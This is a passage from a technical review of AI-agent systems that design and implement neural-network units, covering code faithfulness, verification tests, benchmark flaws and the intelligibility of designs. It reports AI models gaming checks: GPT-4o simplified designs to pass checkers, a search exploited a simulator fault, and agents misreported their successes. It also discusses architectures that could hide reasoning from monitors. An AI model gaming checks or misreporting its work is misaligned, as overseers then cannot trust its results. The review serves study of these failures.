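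The third departure seems to remove the memory altogether. In the formula, the state at position t builds on the state at t − 1. The code looks for that earlier state in the shared dictionary Z, under `h_prev`, and uses zeros if the entry is missing. Because this unit doesn't list `h_prev` among its arguments, the base class never passes it on, and the previous state is always zero. The multi-scale memory looks up its earlier states in the same way and also gets zeros. If the printed code is what ran, no information passes from one token to the next inside the block. This conclusion comes from reading the listing, and Cheng and colleagues don't report it.

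The causality test can't catch this fault, because a unit that ignores all other tokens is causal. The parameters that should scale the old memories multiply zeros, so their gradients are zero but not missing, and a checker that looks only for missing gradients will accept them. The comments don't reveal the fault either, because the memory unit's documentation repeats the proposal's equation. The fault may have begun in the proposal. Its formula takes the previous state from the previous token, but its pseudocode takes the state as an input from outside the unit. The reviewing agent gave this proposal 4.5 out of 5 and praised its mathematics.

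### Why retries favor simpler code

GPT-4o was kept out of the coding role because it simplified designs to get past the checkers. Cheng and colleagues don't report how often it did this, or how often the three models that did write code did. The number of accepted designs that were simplified is therefore unknown. GPT-4o kept its other roles, and 15% of the time it was the observer, which judged whether other models' code matched the proposal.

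Any coder that retries until its code passes is under the same pressure. As an illustration, suppose a coder writes a faithful version in 80% of its attempts, and 15% of those pass. In the other 20% it writes a simplified version, and 60% of those pass because there is less to get wrong. Then

faithful and accepted: 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12

simplified and accepted: 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12

Half of the accepted implementations are simplified, although only a fifth of the attempts were. Allowing more retries makes it more likely that an implementation is accepted, but doesn't change the share of accepted implementations that are simplified.

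Benchmark scores may not correct the problem, because a coder that turns a new unit into a familiar one could score higher as a result. Cheng and colleagues noticed that when GPT-4o wrote proposals, it sometimes stayed close to known structures, such as simple variants of the transformer, yet designs from its proposals had slightly higher fitness than most.

### The observer and the reviewer

Of the two model judges in Genesys, only the observer can notice code that doesn't match the proposal, because the reviewer finishes before any code is written.

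The observer gives each implementation a single rating from 1 to 5, and the code needs more than 3 to pass. The rating covers fit to the proposal, code quality, efficiency, novelty, documentation, tests and how well the unit works with the rest of the block. The observer is instructed to balance faithfulness against potential improvements and, if a check fails, to make helping the coder debug its first priority. A rating of 4 therefore doesn't mean that the code matches the proposal. If the observer averaged five aspects, code with a 1 for fit and a 4 for everything else would get 3.4 and pass. Asking for a separate yes or no on each equation would prevent good documentation from making up for a missing mechanism.

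Cheng and colleagues published the reviewer's ratings, and two of the four models used as reviewers gave ratings that hardly varied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings averaged 4.23 with a standard deviation of 0.11, and GPT-4o's averaged 4.22 with a standard deviation of 0.13. The pass mark was 4, so these two must have rejected few proposals. The ratings from o1-preview and o1-mini averaged 3.64 and 3.78 and varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.72 for both. A proposal's chances of passing must have depended heavily on which model Genesys happened to draw as reviewer.

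The near-zero correlation between these ratings and fitness (about 0.04 in magnitude) measures how well the ratings predict which ideas will work. The observer has a different task, checking whether the code matches the proposal, which it can do by reading the code. Measuring how well a model does this requires testing it on code with known mismatches.

### How many mismatches models find

*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) contains 92 real mismatches between published papers and their code, gathered from bug reports and reproduction studies, and another 543 planted by GPT-5. One real case involves FiLM, a small module that multiplies a layer's values by one computed vector and then adds another. The code first passes both vectors through a sigmoid, a step missing from the paper. This keeps both vectors between 0 and 1, so the module can no longer amplify a value, flip its sign or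 subtract from it.

The best of the 22 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real mismatches. False alarms were less of a problem. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked reports of mismatches that were not already known, 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 86% of GPT-5's were correct.

Newer models do better. In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on the same collection, with somewhat different scoring. It found 58.7% of the mismatches, and 91.5% of its reports were correct. They argue that a single model tends to take a claim from the paper and look for it in the code, so it overlooks steps that appear only in the code. Several agents searching in both directions, from paper to code and from code to paper, found 75% of the mismatches, but only 74% of their reports were correct. Some agents had guessed what a vague claim meant, then reported that the code didn't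 match their guess. Others reported trivial details, such as setup code, that no paper would describe. *Dude* therefore has a paper agent and a code agent settle vague claims between them, and filters out the trivial details. This improved both measures over the methods it was compared with.

An observer in a pipeline like Genesys has less to read than the models tested in *SciCoQA*. A coding step in Genesys produces about 90 lines, whereas the typical *SciCoQA* paper and its code came to about 57,000 tokens, and the models did worse on longer inputs. But the observer can't have seen the proposal in training, because another agent has only just written it. The models in *SciCoQA* had probably seen some of the papers, and most models did worst on the newest ones. Without the paper in the prompt, the leading models still found about half as many real mismatches as they did with it, though the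 code often came with a summary of the paper.

In the earlier example, half of the accepted code was simplified. A judge that caught 58.7% of the simplified versions and never rejected a faithful one would reduce that share to 29%. This is a worthwhile improvement, but too many simplified versions would still pass to treat the judge's approval as proof that code is faithful. The real reduction could be smaller, because a coder that reads the judge's objections may learn to satisfy the judge without fixing the code.

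### Implementing methods from published papers

Several benchmarks measure how often models implement a described method correctly. *LMR-BENCH* builds 28 tasks by removing functions from the original code of 23 papers on language models. The model receives the paper, the rest of the code and a description of the missing function. About three test cases per task compare the results of the model's function with those of the original. A model judge also compares the answer with the original code and classifies it as completely correct, correct in its logic but badly implemented, or wrong in its logic. People sorted the answers into the same three groups.

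| Model | Passed the tests | Completely correct (judge) | Completely correct (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 17.9% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.9% | 7.1% | 32.1% |
| o4-mini | 42.9% | 25.0% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4o as agent | 25.0% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4.1 as agent | 32.1% | 17.9% | 32.1% |
| o4-mini as agent | 35.7% | 35.7% | 39.3% |

In the last three rows, the model worked through OpenHands, a coding agent that can open files and run programs. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the disagreement between the columns is still relevant. Of GPT-4.1's 28 answers, 12 passed the tests, people accepted nine as completely correct, and the judge accepted two. At least three answers therefore passed the tests even though people did not accept them as completely correct.

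This judge was too strict, unlike the Genesys reviewers, who were too generous. It was given the original function and tended to reject correct code that was written differently. When people and the judge directly contradicted each other, the people were nearly always the ones who accepted the code. The most common cause of the agent's errors, at 43%, was an incomplete understanding of the problem, which led it, for example, to leave out a step that the paper only implied.

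In ResearchCodeBench (2025), the set of 212 tasks mentioned earlier, most errors came from programs that ran but did the wrong thing. PaperBench (2025) is more demanding because agents have to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch without seeing the authors' code. A model judge grades the result against a detailed checklist that the papers' authors helped write. Baumgärtner and Gurevych describe these checklists as high-quality but expensive, so a system that produces a thousand designs could hardly have one for each.

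In *RECLAIM*, a more recent test, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce one number, chosen in advance, from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers whose authors had released code, data and trained models. The best rate was 27% without the trained models, and 15% (five of 33 papers) where the authors had released no code. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the strongest models of 2026 may do considerably better.

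How these runs failed is probably a better guide than the rates. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent rebuilt a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. When successful agents had to rebuild a component, they compared it with a figure in the paper before spending computing time on it. The average failed run used 29% of its computing allowance, so the failures weren't due to a shortage of computing time. Agents both overcounted and undercounted their own successes. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43, but a separate model that audited the logs found only ten. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19, and the auditor found 27. The auditor agreed fairly well with human graders, with an F1 of 0.82 (a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect). PaperBench's judge reached 0.83 on individual checklist items.

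### From published methods to new ones

None of these benchmarks measures whether a model that can reproduce published methods will also implement new ones faithfully. A new unit is easier to implement in some respects. The agents in *RECLAIM* had to install software, choose the right experiment and often train a model, and a Genesys coder does none of this. A Genesys proposal also has to include formulas and pseudocode, while a paper may leave out details. Missing the target number doesn't always mean the code was unfaithful. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent carried out the method properly but got a result outside the permitted range.

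But the successful agents checked their work against published results, and a new unit has none. It may also be impossible to implement, whereas somebody has made every published method run at least once. Models may have seen published code in training, and Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge that this could have raised the models' scores wherever code had been released. For a new unit, familiarity with published code could even do harm, because a coder that has seen many memory units with a constant decay could wrongly give the new unit one too.

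A model that fails on published methods will probably fail on new ones too, but a high score on published methods is much weaker evidence that it will succeed on new ones. A direct test wouldn't be hard to set up. People could implement 50 new proposals by hand, keep that code hidden from the agents, and compare its outputs with the outputs of the agents' code.

### Tests that need no reference code

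If a proposal contains equations, a tester can check the code against them even though no correct implementation exists. The simplest way is to write a slow, literal version of the equations and compare the results. For the decaying memory, with one number per token, it looks like this:

```python
def literal(x, w, b):
    h, out = 0.0, []
    for x_t in x:
        a_t = sigmoid(w * x_t + b)
        h = a_t * h + x_t
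        out.append(h)
    return out
```

Suppose a proposal describes a recurrent unit whose decay depends on the input, h_t = σ(w·x_t + b)·h_{t−1} + x_t, where σ is the sigmoid function and h_0 = 0. A simple loop that computes this one token at a time provides reference outputs for checking the agent's code. With w = 1 and b = 0, the inputs 1, 2, −2 give 1, 2.881, −1.657. Code that mistakenly used a constant decay of 0.5 would give 1, 2.5, −0.75. The loop would be far too slow for pretraining, but a test needs only a few dozen tokens.

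Both versions have to use the same parameters, so the tester copies them from one to the other. In this example, that step already exposes the fault, because the constant version has no parameter to hold w. As with other tests, a separate model call should write the loop from the proposal alone. Even then, both versions may implement the same wrong reading of an ambiguous proposal.

Another test needs no second program, because it checks a consequence of the equation. The first token's contribution passes through two decays before it reaches the third output, so a fraction a₂ × a₃ of it should survive. Since a₂ depends on the second token, changing the second token should change how much of the first one survives. To measure this, set the third token to 0, which makes a₃ equal to 0.5, and raise the first token from 1 to 2:

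| Second token | Third output when the first token is 1 | Third output when the first token is 2 | Change | Change with a constant decay of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.88 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| −2 | −0.94 | −0.88 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The proposed unit keeps 44% of the first token's contribution in one case and 6% in the other. The constant version keeps 25% in both, so it fails. VQH as printed would fail an even simpler test, which changes the first token and checks that the third output changes, because its third output would stay the same. This test is the reverse of the causality test, since it requires earlier tokens to affect later outputs.

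The equations also determine which symmetries the code should have. With a constant decay, doubling every input exactly doubles every output. The proposed unit's decay depends on the input, so its outputs shouldn't exactly double. For the inputs 1, 2, 0 its third output is 1.44, and for 2, 4, 0 it is 2.98 instead of 2.88. If the code's outputs double exactly, its decay ignores the input. Other designs should have a symmetry. For example, if an attention unit has no information about position, swapping two earlier tokens should leave its last output unchanged.

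When a unit modifies an earlier one, a tester can switch the modification off and compare the unit with its parent. Suppose the parent has a constant decay of σ(b). Setting w to zero gives the new unit the same decay at every position, so its outputs should equal the parent's. For the inputs 1, 2, 0 and b = 0, the third output should be 1.25 in both. A different result means that the coder changed something else as well. The unfaithful version also passes this test, because it is identical to the parent, so the tester needs a second test that the parent would fail, such as the one in the table.

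Finally, a tester can disable the mechanism named in the proposal and see whether any output changes. In VQH, a parameter called alpha, which starts at 0.9, sets how much of the old memories to keep. If the printed code is what ran, setting alpha to zero would change nothing, because alpha only multiplies zeros. The test takes seconds on an untrained unit. It can wrongly flag a mechanism that the designer deliberately started at zero, so the tester should first fill the parameters with random numbers, as in the causality test.

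## Training accepted designs and reading the results

Pretraining is the only step that measures whether a design's idea helps. Good benchmark scores after pretraining show that the code works as a language model, but they are much weaker evidence that the new unit is an improvement or that its code matches the proposal.

### The ladder of scales

Cheng and colleagues call their training schedule a ladder of scales. Every design starts at 14 million parameters, and each larger size has fewer runs available:

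| Parameters | Runs | Training tokens per run | GPU-hours per run | GPU-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1,000 | 0.7 billion | 1.0 | 967 |
| 31 million | 400 | 1.2 billion | 1.9 | 777 |
| 70 million | 150 | 2.1 billion | 4.5 | 669 |
| 125 million | 40 | 2.5 billion | 19.5 | 780 |
| 350 million | 5 | 50 billion | – | – |

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. The figures are the paper's middle estimates, based on an ordinary transformer. Each of the four smaller sizes used roughly the same total, about 3,200 GPU-hours for all four combined. Training all 1,000 designs at 125 million parameters would have taken about 19,500 GPU-hours.

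Genesys releases the larger runs gradually. Every 2.5 runs at 14 million parameters make one run at 31 million available, so early designs can't use up the larger runs before later designs exist. The system chooses which design to train next based on its fitness and the number of sizes at which it has already been trained. About 85% of the time, it picks from designs that score in the top quarter but have been trained at few sizes.

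The ladder works only if small models rank designs in roughly the same order as large ones. Cheng and colleagues trained ten models at both 125 and 350 million parameters, which allows a limited check. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.68, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. Results at the smaller size are therefore a useful guide, but they don't reliably identify the best model. The model that ranked first at 125 million parameters ranked fifth at 350 million. No similar check exists for designs that never advanced past 14 million parameters.

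Benchmarks are also of little use for judging models this small. Across all the training runs in the search, scores on HellaSwag, where a model must choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, stayed between 25.0% and 26.5%, close to the random baseline of 26.0%. No model scored above 1.3% on LAMBADA, where it must predict a passage's last word.

### What stops a training run

Before training, the program that adjusts each model's size adds blocks first and, if the model exceeds its target size, narrows the token vectors by 16 numbers at a time. Narrowing can expose code that works only at certain widths. For example, an attention unit that splits each vector evenly among 12 heads runs at a width of 768 but not at 752. The program repeats the forward pass after every change and reports an error if it can't find a suitable size.

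During training, Genesys stops a run if any of these things happens:

- The overall size of the gradient exceeds 10,000.
- The loss exceeds 10,000, or falls to zero or below.
- A training step takes about ten times as long as it does for a GPT of the same size.
- The program raises an error.

The limits on loss stop a run only when training collapses completely. Genesys uses a 32,000-token vocabulary, so an untrained model's loss starts near 10.4, and a run whose loss climbed from 3 to 9 would continue. A run would also continue if a leak brought its loss down to 0.1.

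ASI-Arch is stricter and discards any design whose training loss is more than 10% below the baseline's, because Xu and colleagues consider a gap that large a likely sign of a leak. This rule would also discard a genuine improvement of that size. The system also stops runs that train at less than half the baseline's speed.

Genesys rejects a design only after more than three of its eight training machines have reported an error, because a failed run may be due to a lost connection or a machine that another job has claimed. This protects sound designs, but a broken one can waste four runs.

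Design sessions failed 16.0% of the time, 6.3% during design and 9.7% during verification, the stage that covers training and evaluation. Cheng and colleagues don't break down the verification failures by cause, but they mention that some runs diverge late in training, when a failure wastes the most computing time.

They also measured how often verification failed when they removed parts of the system:

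| Version | Verification errors | Rise in average fitness over the first 300 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| No literature search | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| No training results to guide selection | 27.3% | 2.2% |
| Only the five human designs as parents | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Only human parents, but agents can read about new designs | 23.7% | 2.8% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that knowing which designs scored well helps the system avoid later errors. Inheritance may explain part of this benefit. When the system uses scores to choose parents, most parents have already trained successfully, and a mutation keeps most of the parent's code. Without scores, an untrainable design can become a parent. Inheritance can't be the whole explanation, though, because the versions limited to human parents always started from sound designs and still failed more than a fifth of the time. The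 one-point difference for literature search could easily be due to chance.

### Reading the Genesys results

For the final comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained their five best designs and five human ones on 25 billion tokens at 125 million parameters and 50 billion tokens at 350 million. The scores below are average accuracies over nine benchmarks:

| Model | Average at 125 million | Average at 350 million | Benchmarks led at 350 million |
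|---|---|---|---|
| Geogate (agents) | 57.66 | 61.81 | WSC |
| GPT | 57.04 | 61.78 | none |
| Mamba2 | 58.37 | 61.45 | RTE |
| RWKV7 | 56.77 | 61.14 | Inverse Scaling |
| HMamba (agents) | 58.39 | 60.61 | WinoGrande, SST-2 |
| HippoVQ (agents) | 57.06 | 59.80 | MRPC |
| RetNet | 55.94 | 59.78 | CoLA |
| TTT | 55.66 | 59.71 | none |
| SRN (agents) | 55.72 | 59.57 | WNLI |
| VQH (agents) | 56.21 | 59.05 | BLiMP |

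The paper's abstract emphasizes that the agents' designs beat the human ones on six of the nine benchmarks. Five designs share those six wins, and no design leads on more than two benchmarks. If the two groups were equally good and the benchmarks independent, the agents' group would win at least six of nine about a quarter of the time. At 350 million parameters, the agents' designs average 60.2 and the human designs 60.8.

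Geogate's average over nine benchmarks is 0.03 points higher than GPT's, and it would have no lead without one correct answer on MRPC, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. The correct answer is yes for 279 of MRPC's 408 questions, so a model that always outputs yes scores 68.38%, the same as GPT. Geogate got one more question right and scored 68.63%, which added 0.027 points to its average.

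HMamba's narrow lead over Mamba2 at 125 million parameters also comes from MRPC, where HMamba scored 68.38% and Mamba2 62.99%. On the other eight benchmarks, Mamba2 leads with an average of 57.8% to HMamba's 57.1%.

MRPC has far too much influence on these averages. If a model answered yes to every MRPC question instead of no, its MRPC score would rise by 36.8 points and its overall average by 4.1, which is more than the 2.8 points separating the best and worst of the ten models at 350 million parameters.

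The method for choosing benchmarks made this problem more likely. After the search, Cheng and colleagues selected nine benchmarks from a larger set, preferring those on which the trained designs' scores varied most, because they took variation as a sign that a task could be learned. Scores varied most on MRPC, from 31.1% to 68.6%, but a model would get almost exactly the lower score by always answering no and the higher one by always answering yes.

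They also kept WNLI, which has only 71 questions, because it is widely used. SRN's winning WNLI score of 65.52% can't be right, because 46 correct answers give 64.79% and 47 give 66.20%. HippoVQ's winning score on MRPC doesn't match a whole number of correct answers either. Neither error changes which group leads on those benchmarks.

Geogate, a transformer with a new attention unit, tied with the ordinary transformer. HMamba, a variant of Mamba2, tied with Mamba2 at the smaller size. Zhao and colleagues saw larger differences just from retraining one model from different random starting points. The results show that models from late 2024 could write new blocks that trained stably and performed about as well as human designs, but not that the new blocks were better. The comparison may have been slightly unfair to the agents' designs, because they all shared one set of training settings while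 the human designs used their own published settings.

### Later searches

ASI-Arch and the more recent project by Liu and colleagues searched for new forms of linear attention. Linear attention replaces ordinary attention with a fixed-size memory, so processing a text twice as long takes only about twice as much work.

| | Genesys | ASI-Arch | Context-First DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs trained in the search | 1,062 | 1,773 experiments | 63 |
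| Starting size | 14 million | 20 million | 150 million |
| Largest size | 350 million | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Designs trained at the largest size | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Training tokens at the largest size | 50 billion | 15 billion | 87 billion |
| Main baseline | Five human designs | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet-2 |

ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments, and 1,350 of them produced a design that beat DeltaNet at 20 million parameters, so the baseline was easy to beat at that size. Xu and colleagues retrained roughly 150 of the designs at 340 million parameters and kept 105 that they call state of the art, meaning the best in their own comparison at that size.

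Xu and colleagues then trained five designs at 1.3 billion parameters. The best averaged 52.01% over 14 accuracy benchmarks, 0.97 points above DeltaNet. Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, was 0.34 points above DeltaNet. However, eight of the 14 benchmarks had guided the search. The best design's advantage over DeltaNet was 1.52 points on those eight and 0.25 on the six new ones. They argue that the gains don't come from overfitting to the search benchmarks. The average gain of all five designs stayed positive on the new benchmarks, but it shrank from 0.77 to 0.29 points.

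The five designs also process 18% to 32% fewer training tokens per second than DeltaNet and need 42% to 99% more memory. Given the same training time, DeltaNet could have learned from at least a fifth more text.

ASI-Arch has one agent write the idea and its code in a single step. Xu and colleagues do this to prevent mismatches that arise when one agent implements another's description. But this leaves a tester with no earlier proposal to check the code against. In a recent test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 37.4% of ASI-Arch's attempts produced a trained design that met the requirements, compared with 8.3% for OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system for evolving code.

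Pepe and colleagues ran separate tests of writing new units (AIRA-Design) and arranging existing ones (AIRA-Compose). On two tasks from the Long Range Arena benchmark, document matching and text classification, the new attention mechanisms came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human designs but did not beat them. Two of the new arrangements, trained at 1 billion parameters, were 2.4% and 3.8% more accurate than Meta's Llama 3.2. The baselines differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results fit the view that new units are harder to get right than new arrangements.

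An agent in AIRA-Design also set a record on autoresearch with 0.968 bits per byte, but that score measures a whole training script rather than any particular unit.

A team of 16 GPT-6 Astra agents produced Context-First DeltaNet. Its baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2, stores information in a matrix and reads out a different part for each query. The new design adds a vector that makes the same contribution to every query. When the combined memory predicts a value wrongly, the unit corrects the vector first and then uses the matrix to correct the remaining error.

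Liu and colleagues gave every candidate the same total amount of arithmetic, so designs that needed more arithmetic per token were trained on fewer tokens. This is a fairer test than ASI-Arch's. A separate agent wrote the code from the final specification, and a program compared the number of parameters with the number specified. Training steps could take at most 1.2 times as long as the baseline's. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither the parameter count nor a successful training run proves that the code matches the specification.

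At 1.3 billion parameters, Context-First DeltaNet beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 16.05 to 15.74, and average accuracy on eight commonsense benchmarks rose from 52.65% to 54.53%. More than 40% of the accuracy gain came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which always answering yes scores about 62%. Context-First DeltaNet scored 62.8% on BoolQ, and Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 56.3%. On artificial retrieval tests, the new design's advantage shrank from 4.0 points at 150 million parameters to 0.4 at 1.3 billion. Each model was trained only once, so the smallest of these differences may not be real.

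### What a good score says about the code

Training adjusts the parameters to suit whatever the code computes, including its faults. Suppose a proposal divides the result of a gated layer by 8 before the final matrix W₂, and the coder forgets the division. W₂ can learn values one-eighth as large, so the trained layer computes what the proposal described and the benchmark score can't reveal the fault.

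Training can't fully repair a missing mechanism, but other parts of the network can sometimes partly compensate for it. If a coder leaves out a memory, for instance, an attention unit elsewhere may carry the same information. The score may then be lower than it should be, but nobody will notice without a correct version to compare it with.

VQH's BLiMP score shows the risk of inferring too much about code from a benchmark. Each BLiMP question pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and the model should give the grammatical one a higher probability. To prefer "the cats on the mat sleep" to "the cats on the mat sleeps", the model needs information from "cats" when it reaches the verb several words later. VQH's printed code appears to pass no information between tokens, yet VQH scored 94.4%, the highest of the ten models. Either the code that ran was different from the printed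 code, or the score reflects something other than grammar.

Two other figures suggest a problem with the scoring. The random baseline got 69.75%, although guessing should give 50%. At least one design in the search got 100% on about 65,000 questions, which is not credible for a model with at most 125 million parameters. Ties could explain both results. If the scoring program always lists the grammatical sentence first and picks the first option in a tie, a broken model that gives both sentences the same score will get 100%.

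### The cache-policy case

A search can also exploit a fault in its evaluator. The clearest documented example comes from computer hardware. A cache is a small, fast memory close to the processor, and a replacement policy determines what to remove when the cache is full. In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve to write new policies and scored each one by how fast a simulated processor ran with it.

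One result, Policy12, appeared to beat the best human policy by 3% in one setup and 4% in another. It let some writes skip the cache, but the simulator, ChampSim, doesn't support this, so those writes disappeared instead of going to main memory. This left more room in the cache for useful data and reduced traffic to main memory, which made the processor look faster.

ChampSim has a check against skipped writes, but the compiler removes such checks when it optimizes a program for speed. Gupta and colleagues needed the optimized version because a single simulation could take over 12 hours. The simulator replays recorded memory accesses without computing the program's results, so the lost data never produced a wrong answer.

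The same system produced Policy31, whose gains of 0.7% and 0.9% appear to be genuine. To find their source, Gupta and colleagues switched its new mechanisms on one at a time. Two accounted for most of the improvement. One keeps frequently used data in the cache for longer, and the other admits less new data when the cache is under pressure.

Ranking the two policies by score alone would have put the broken one first. The researchers found the fault by manual inspection, according to a 2026 post on the Computer Architecture Today blog. The post recommends at least one check outside the search, such as new test programs, a second simulator or a targeted test of the claimed mechanism.

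The search for Context-First DeltaNet shows why this matters for neural networks, even when no code is broken. To save time, Liu and colleagues used a simplified retrieval test during the search. It gave the model the first token of the answer, then checked whether the model could predict each remaining token from the correct ones before it. The final evaluation required the model to generate the whole answer. On the simplest task, with texts of about 4,000 tokens, the 150-million-parameter model scored 98% on the simplified test and 1% on the final evaluation, while the baseline scored 25% and 19%.

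The model could apparently continue an answer but not start one. A fault in the text-generation code seems less likely, because the same model did well on another retrieval task in the full evaluation. The search had selected this design partly for an ability that the simplified test exaggerated. At 1.3 billion parameters the weakness disappeared, and the model scored 99.6% on the full version of the task.

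### Redesigning a network during training

Checks before pretraining rely on the code staying the same until training ends. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the code can change during training. An agent examines a network while it is learning, looks for what it fails to learn, and changes the data, the training objective, the update rule or the network itself. The agent can also write small programs and insert them as new layers, which the company calls code layers.

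In one experiment, a transformer learned to run classical algorithms on problems of certain sizes but failed at the sizes in between, even with twice as much training. Adding code layers during training raised accuracy at the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. doubleAI describes its results as early.

A checker that ran only before training would never examine these layers. One of them lets a language model correct itself using its recent errors. This is causal if the model uses its error in predicting the tenth token only after that token has arrived. If the code is off by one position, the layer uses the error while the model is still predicting the tenth token, and the error reveals that token.

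A pipeline could pause training and rerun its checks whenever the agent adds a layer. Causality tests are quick enough for this. Testing whether a layer is faithful would also require the agent to write down what the layer should compute before adding it.

Designs also become harder to compare. In another of the company's experiments, layers added during training behaved differently from the same layers present from the start. Reproducing such a model or finding out which layer helped therefore requires both the finished code and a record of every change the agent made, with its training step.

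## Making a generated design intelligible for later inspection

A design may stay in use long after the agents that wrote it have finished. Anyone who wants to understand it then has only the code and whatever record the agents left. The design is intelligible if a competent reader can tell from this material what the unit computes and why each part is there. Intelligibility differs from faithfulness. For example, the gated layer with its gate deleted is unfaithful, but any programmer in the field can read it because it is a plain two-matrix layer.

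### Who reads a design later

Engineers read a unit's code when something goes wrong. Kim and colleagues found the faulty sum in Zamba2 by comparing six implementations of similar memories, four of which were correct. A newly invented unit has no similar implementations to compare it with, so an engineer must first work out what the formula should have been.

Researchers read the code to find out where an improvement came from. When Gupta and colleagues switched on the mechanisms of Policy31 one at a time, they had to know where each one began and ended. If two mechanisms share parameters, switching one off also changes the other, which makes the experiment hard to interpret.

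Interpretability researchers study what a trained network has learned to compute, and they use its architecture to decide where to look. They might search a recurrent unit named "memory" for traces of earlier words, and they will waste that effort if the unit stores nothing.

Overseers of AI-run research have another reason to read new units, which is that a unit can change what they can monitor. Many models write out their reasoning as text before they answer, and a monitor can read that text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn that architectures which reason in hidden states could remove this readable reasoning. A recurrent memory doesn't remove it by itself, since a model with one can still write out its reasoning. A loop that feeds a block's output back into its input many times before the model produces a word is closer to what they warn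 about. The two can differ by a few lines of code, and an overseer who approves new units has to be able to tell them apart.

### A procedure for judging intelligibility

A reader can test a design in five steps, ideally without opening the proposal until the last one:

1. Restate the unit in equations, using only the code. Work out the equations separately for some random inputs and compare the results with the unit's outputs.
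2. Compare each name with what the named part computes.
3. Look for parts that have no effect on the output or that duplicate another part.
4. Predict what a particular edit would change, write the prediction down, then make the edit and run the code.
5. Look up the recorded reason for each choice, including the constants.

The equations and predictions can turn out to be wrong, so they are better evidence of understanding than a reader's impression that the code is clear. Tidy names and long comments alone can create that impression.

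### VQH in four equations

VQH suits this procedure because Cheng and colleagues published its proposal, its review and its code together. The block consists of a root and three smaller units that run in sequence. If the printed code is what ran, it does the following to a token's vector x:

h = (1 − σ(W_s x + b_s)) ⊙ tanh(W_h x + b_h)

p_k = exp(−‖h − c_k‖ / 0.1) / Σ_j exp(−‖h − c_j‖ / 0.1)

q = Σ_k p_k c_k

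y = (β₁W₁ + β₂W₂ + β₃W₃) q + b

The first line is a gated layer, much like the one in an ordinary feed-forward unit. The second compares h with a codebook of 512 learned vectors, c₁ to c₅₁₂, and gives each a weight p_k, which is larger for closer vectors. The third line uses these weights to average the codebook, which is the usual method but an assumption about this unit. The last line scales the average by three learned numbers and multiplies it by a matrix with three parts.

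The equations use only the current token. The root also doesn't add the block's input back to its output, so all information about a token has to pass through the codebook. A stack of these blocks can only predict the next token from the current one. In principle, a large table of how often each token follows another could do the same.

VQH's algebra is short, which makes it fairly easy to understand, but the gating unit's code refers to an old state, `h_prev`, that never arrives. This is visible only in the base class, so a reader who looked at the unit alone would wrongly include `h_prev` in the first equation. Comparing outputs would expose the mistake only in a test with at least two blocks, because the first block has no old state in either version.

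### Names that don't match

The names in VQH follow the proposal more closely than they follow the code:

| Name | What it suggests | What the printed code does |
|---|---|---|
| `SelectiveGatingUnit` | Decides how much of an old state to keep | Applies a gated layer to the current token |
| `VectorQuantization` | Replaces a vector with the nearest of 512 codes | Gives all 512 codes a weight |
| `HierarchicalMemoryIntegrator` | Combines memories at three time scales | Multiplies the current vector by a matrix |
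| `h_prev` | The state at the previous token | Would hold the same token's state from the block below |

The name `VectorQuantization` is at least partly right, because the unit sometimes comes close to choosing the nearest code outright. If the two nearest codes are at distances of 1.0 and 1.2, and the others are much further away, the nearest gets about 88% of the weight. If the distances are 1.00 and 1.02, the split is about 55% to 45%. Every number in the codebook starts between −1/512 and 1/512, so at first all the codes should be almost equally far from any token's h. The weighted average is then nearly the same for every token, and the unit barely distinguishes between tokens until training has spread the codes out.

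Documentation doesn't correct these names. The memory unit has roughly 95 lines of documentation, which describe long-range memory throughout, and fewer than 40 lines of code. A reader in a hurry would probably read the documentation and skip the code.

### Parts that do nothing

Because the old memories are always zero, the nine lines that fetch and shift them do nothing, and neither do the three alpha parameters.

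The matrix with three parts is a subtler case. Each part was meant to process a different memory, but all three receive the same vector q, so a single matrix could replace them. At a width of 768, the block has about 3.3 million parameters, and about 1.2 million of them (35%) add nothing to what it can compute. A search for unused parameters won't find these, because they all affect the output and receive gradients.

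The unit's documentation also lists an extra loss for training the codebook, and the unit can return this loss through the shared dictionary Z. But the printed template for the full model returns only the token vectors and discards Z after the last block, so a loss stored there would not affect training.

This may explain why the coder gave all the codes a weight when the proposal specified choosing the nearest one. In the proposal's pseudocode, the codebook gets its gradient only from the extra loss, so without that loss the checker should have reported the codebook as unused. Weighting all the codes lets the ordinary loss train them, so the change may have been a sensible repair. However, the documentation still describes choosing the nearest code, so a later reader has to guess what happened.

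### Predicting the effect of an edit

With the four equations and the base class in hand, a reader can make fairly specific predictions:

| Edit | Predicted effect |
|---|---|
| Let the gating unit accept `h_prev` | None, because the root has already dropped it |
| Let the root accept it too and pass it on | Each token's state mixes with its own state from the block below, but still not with other tokens |
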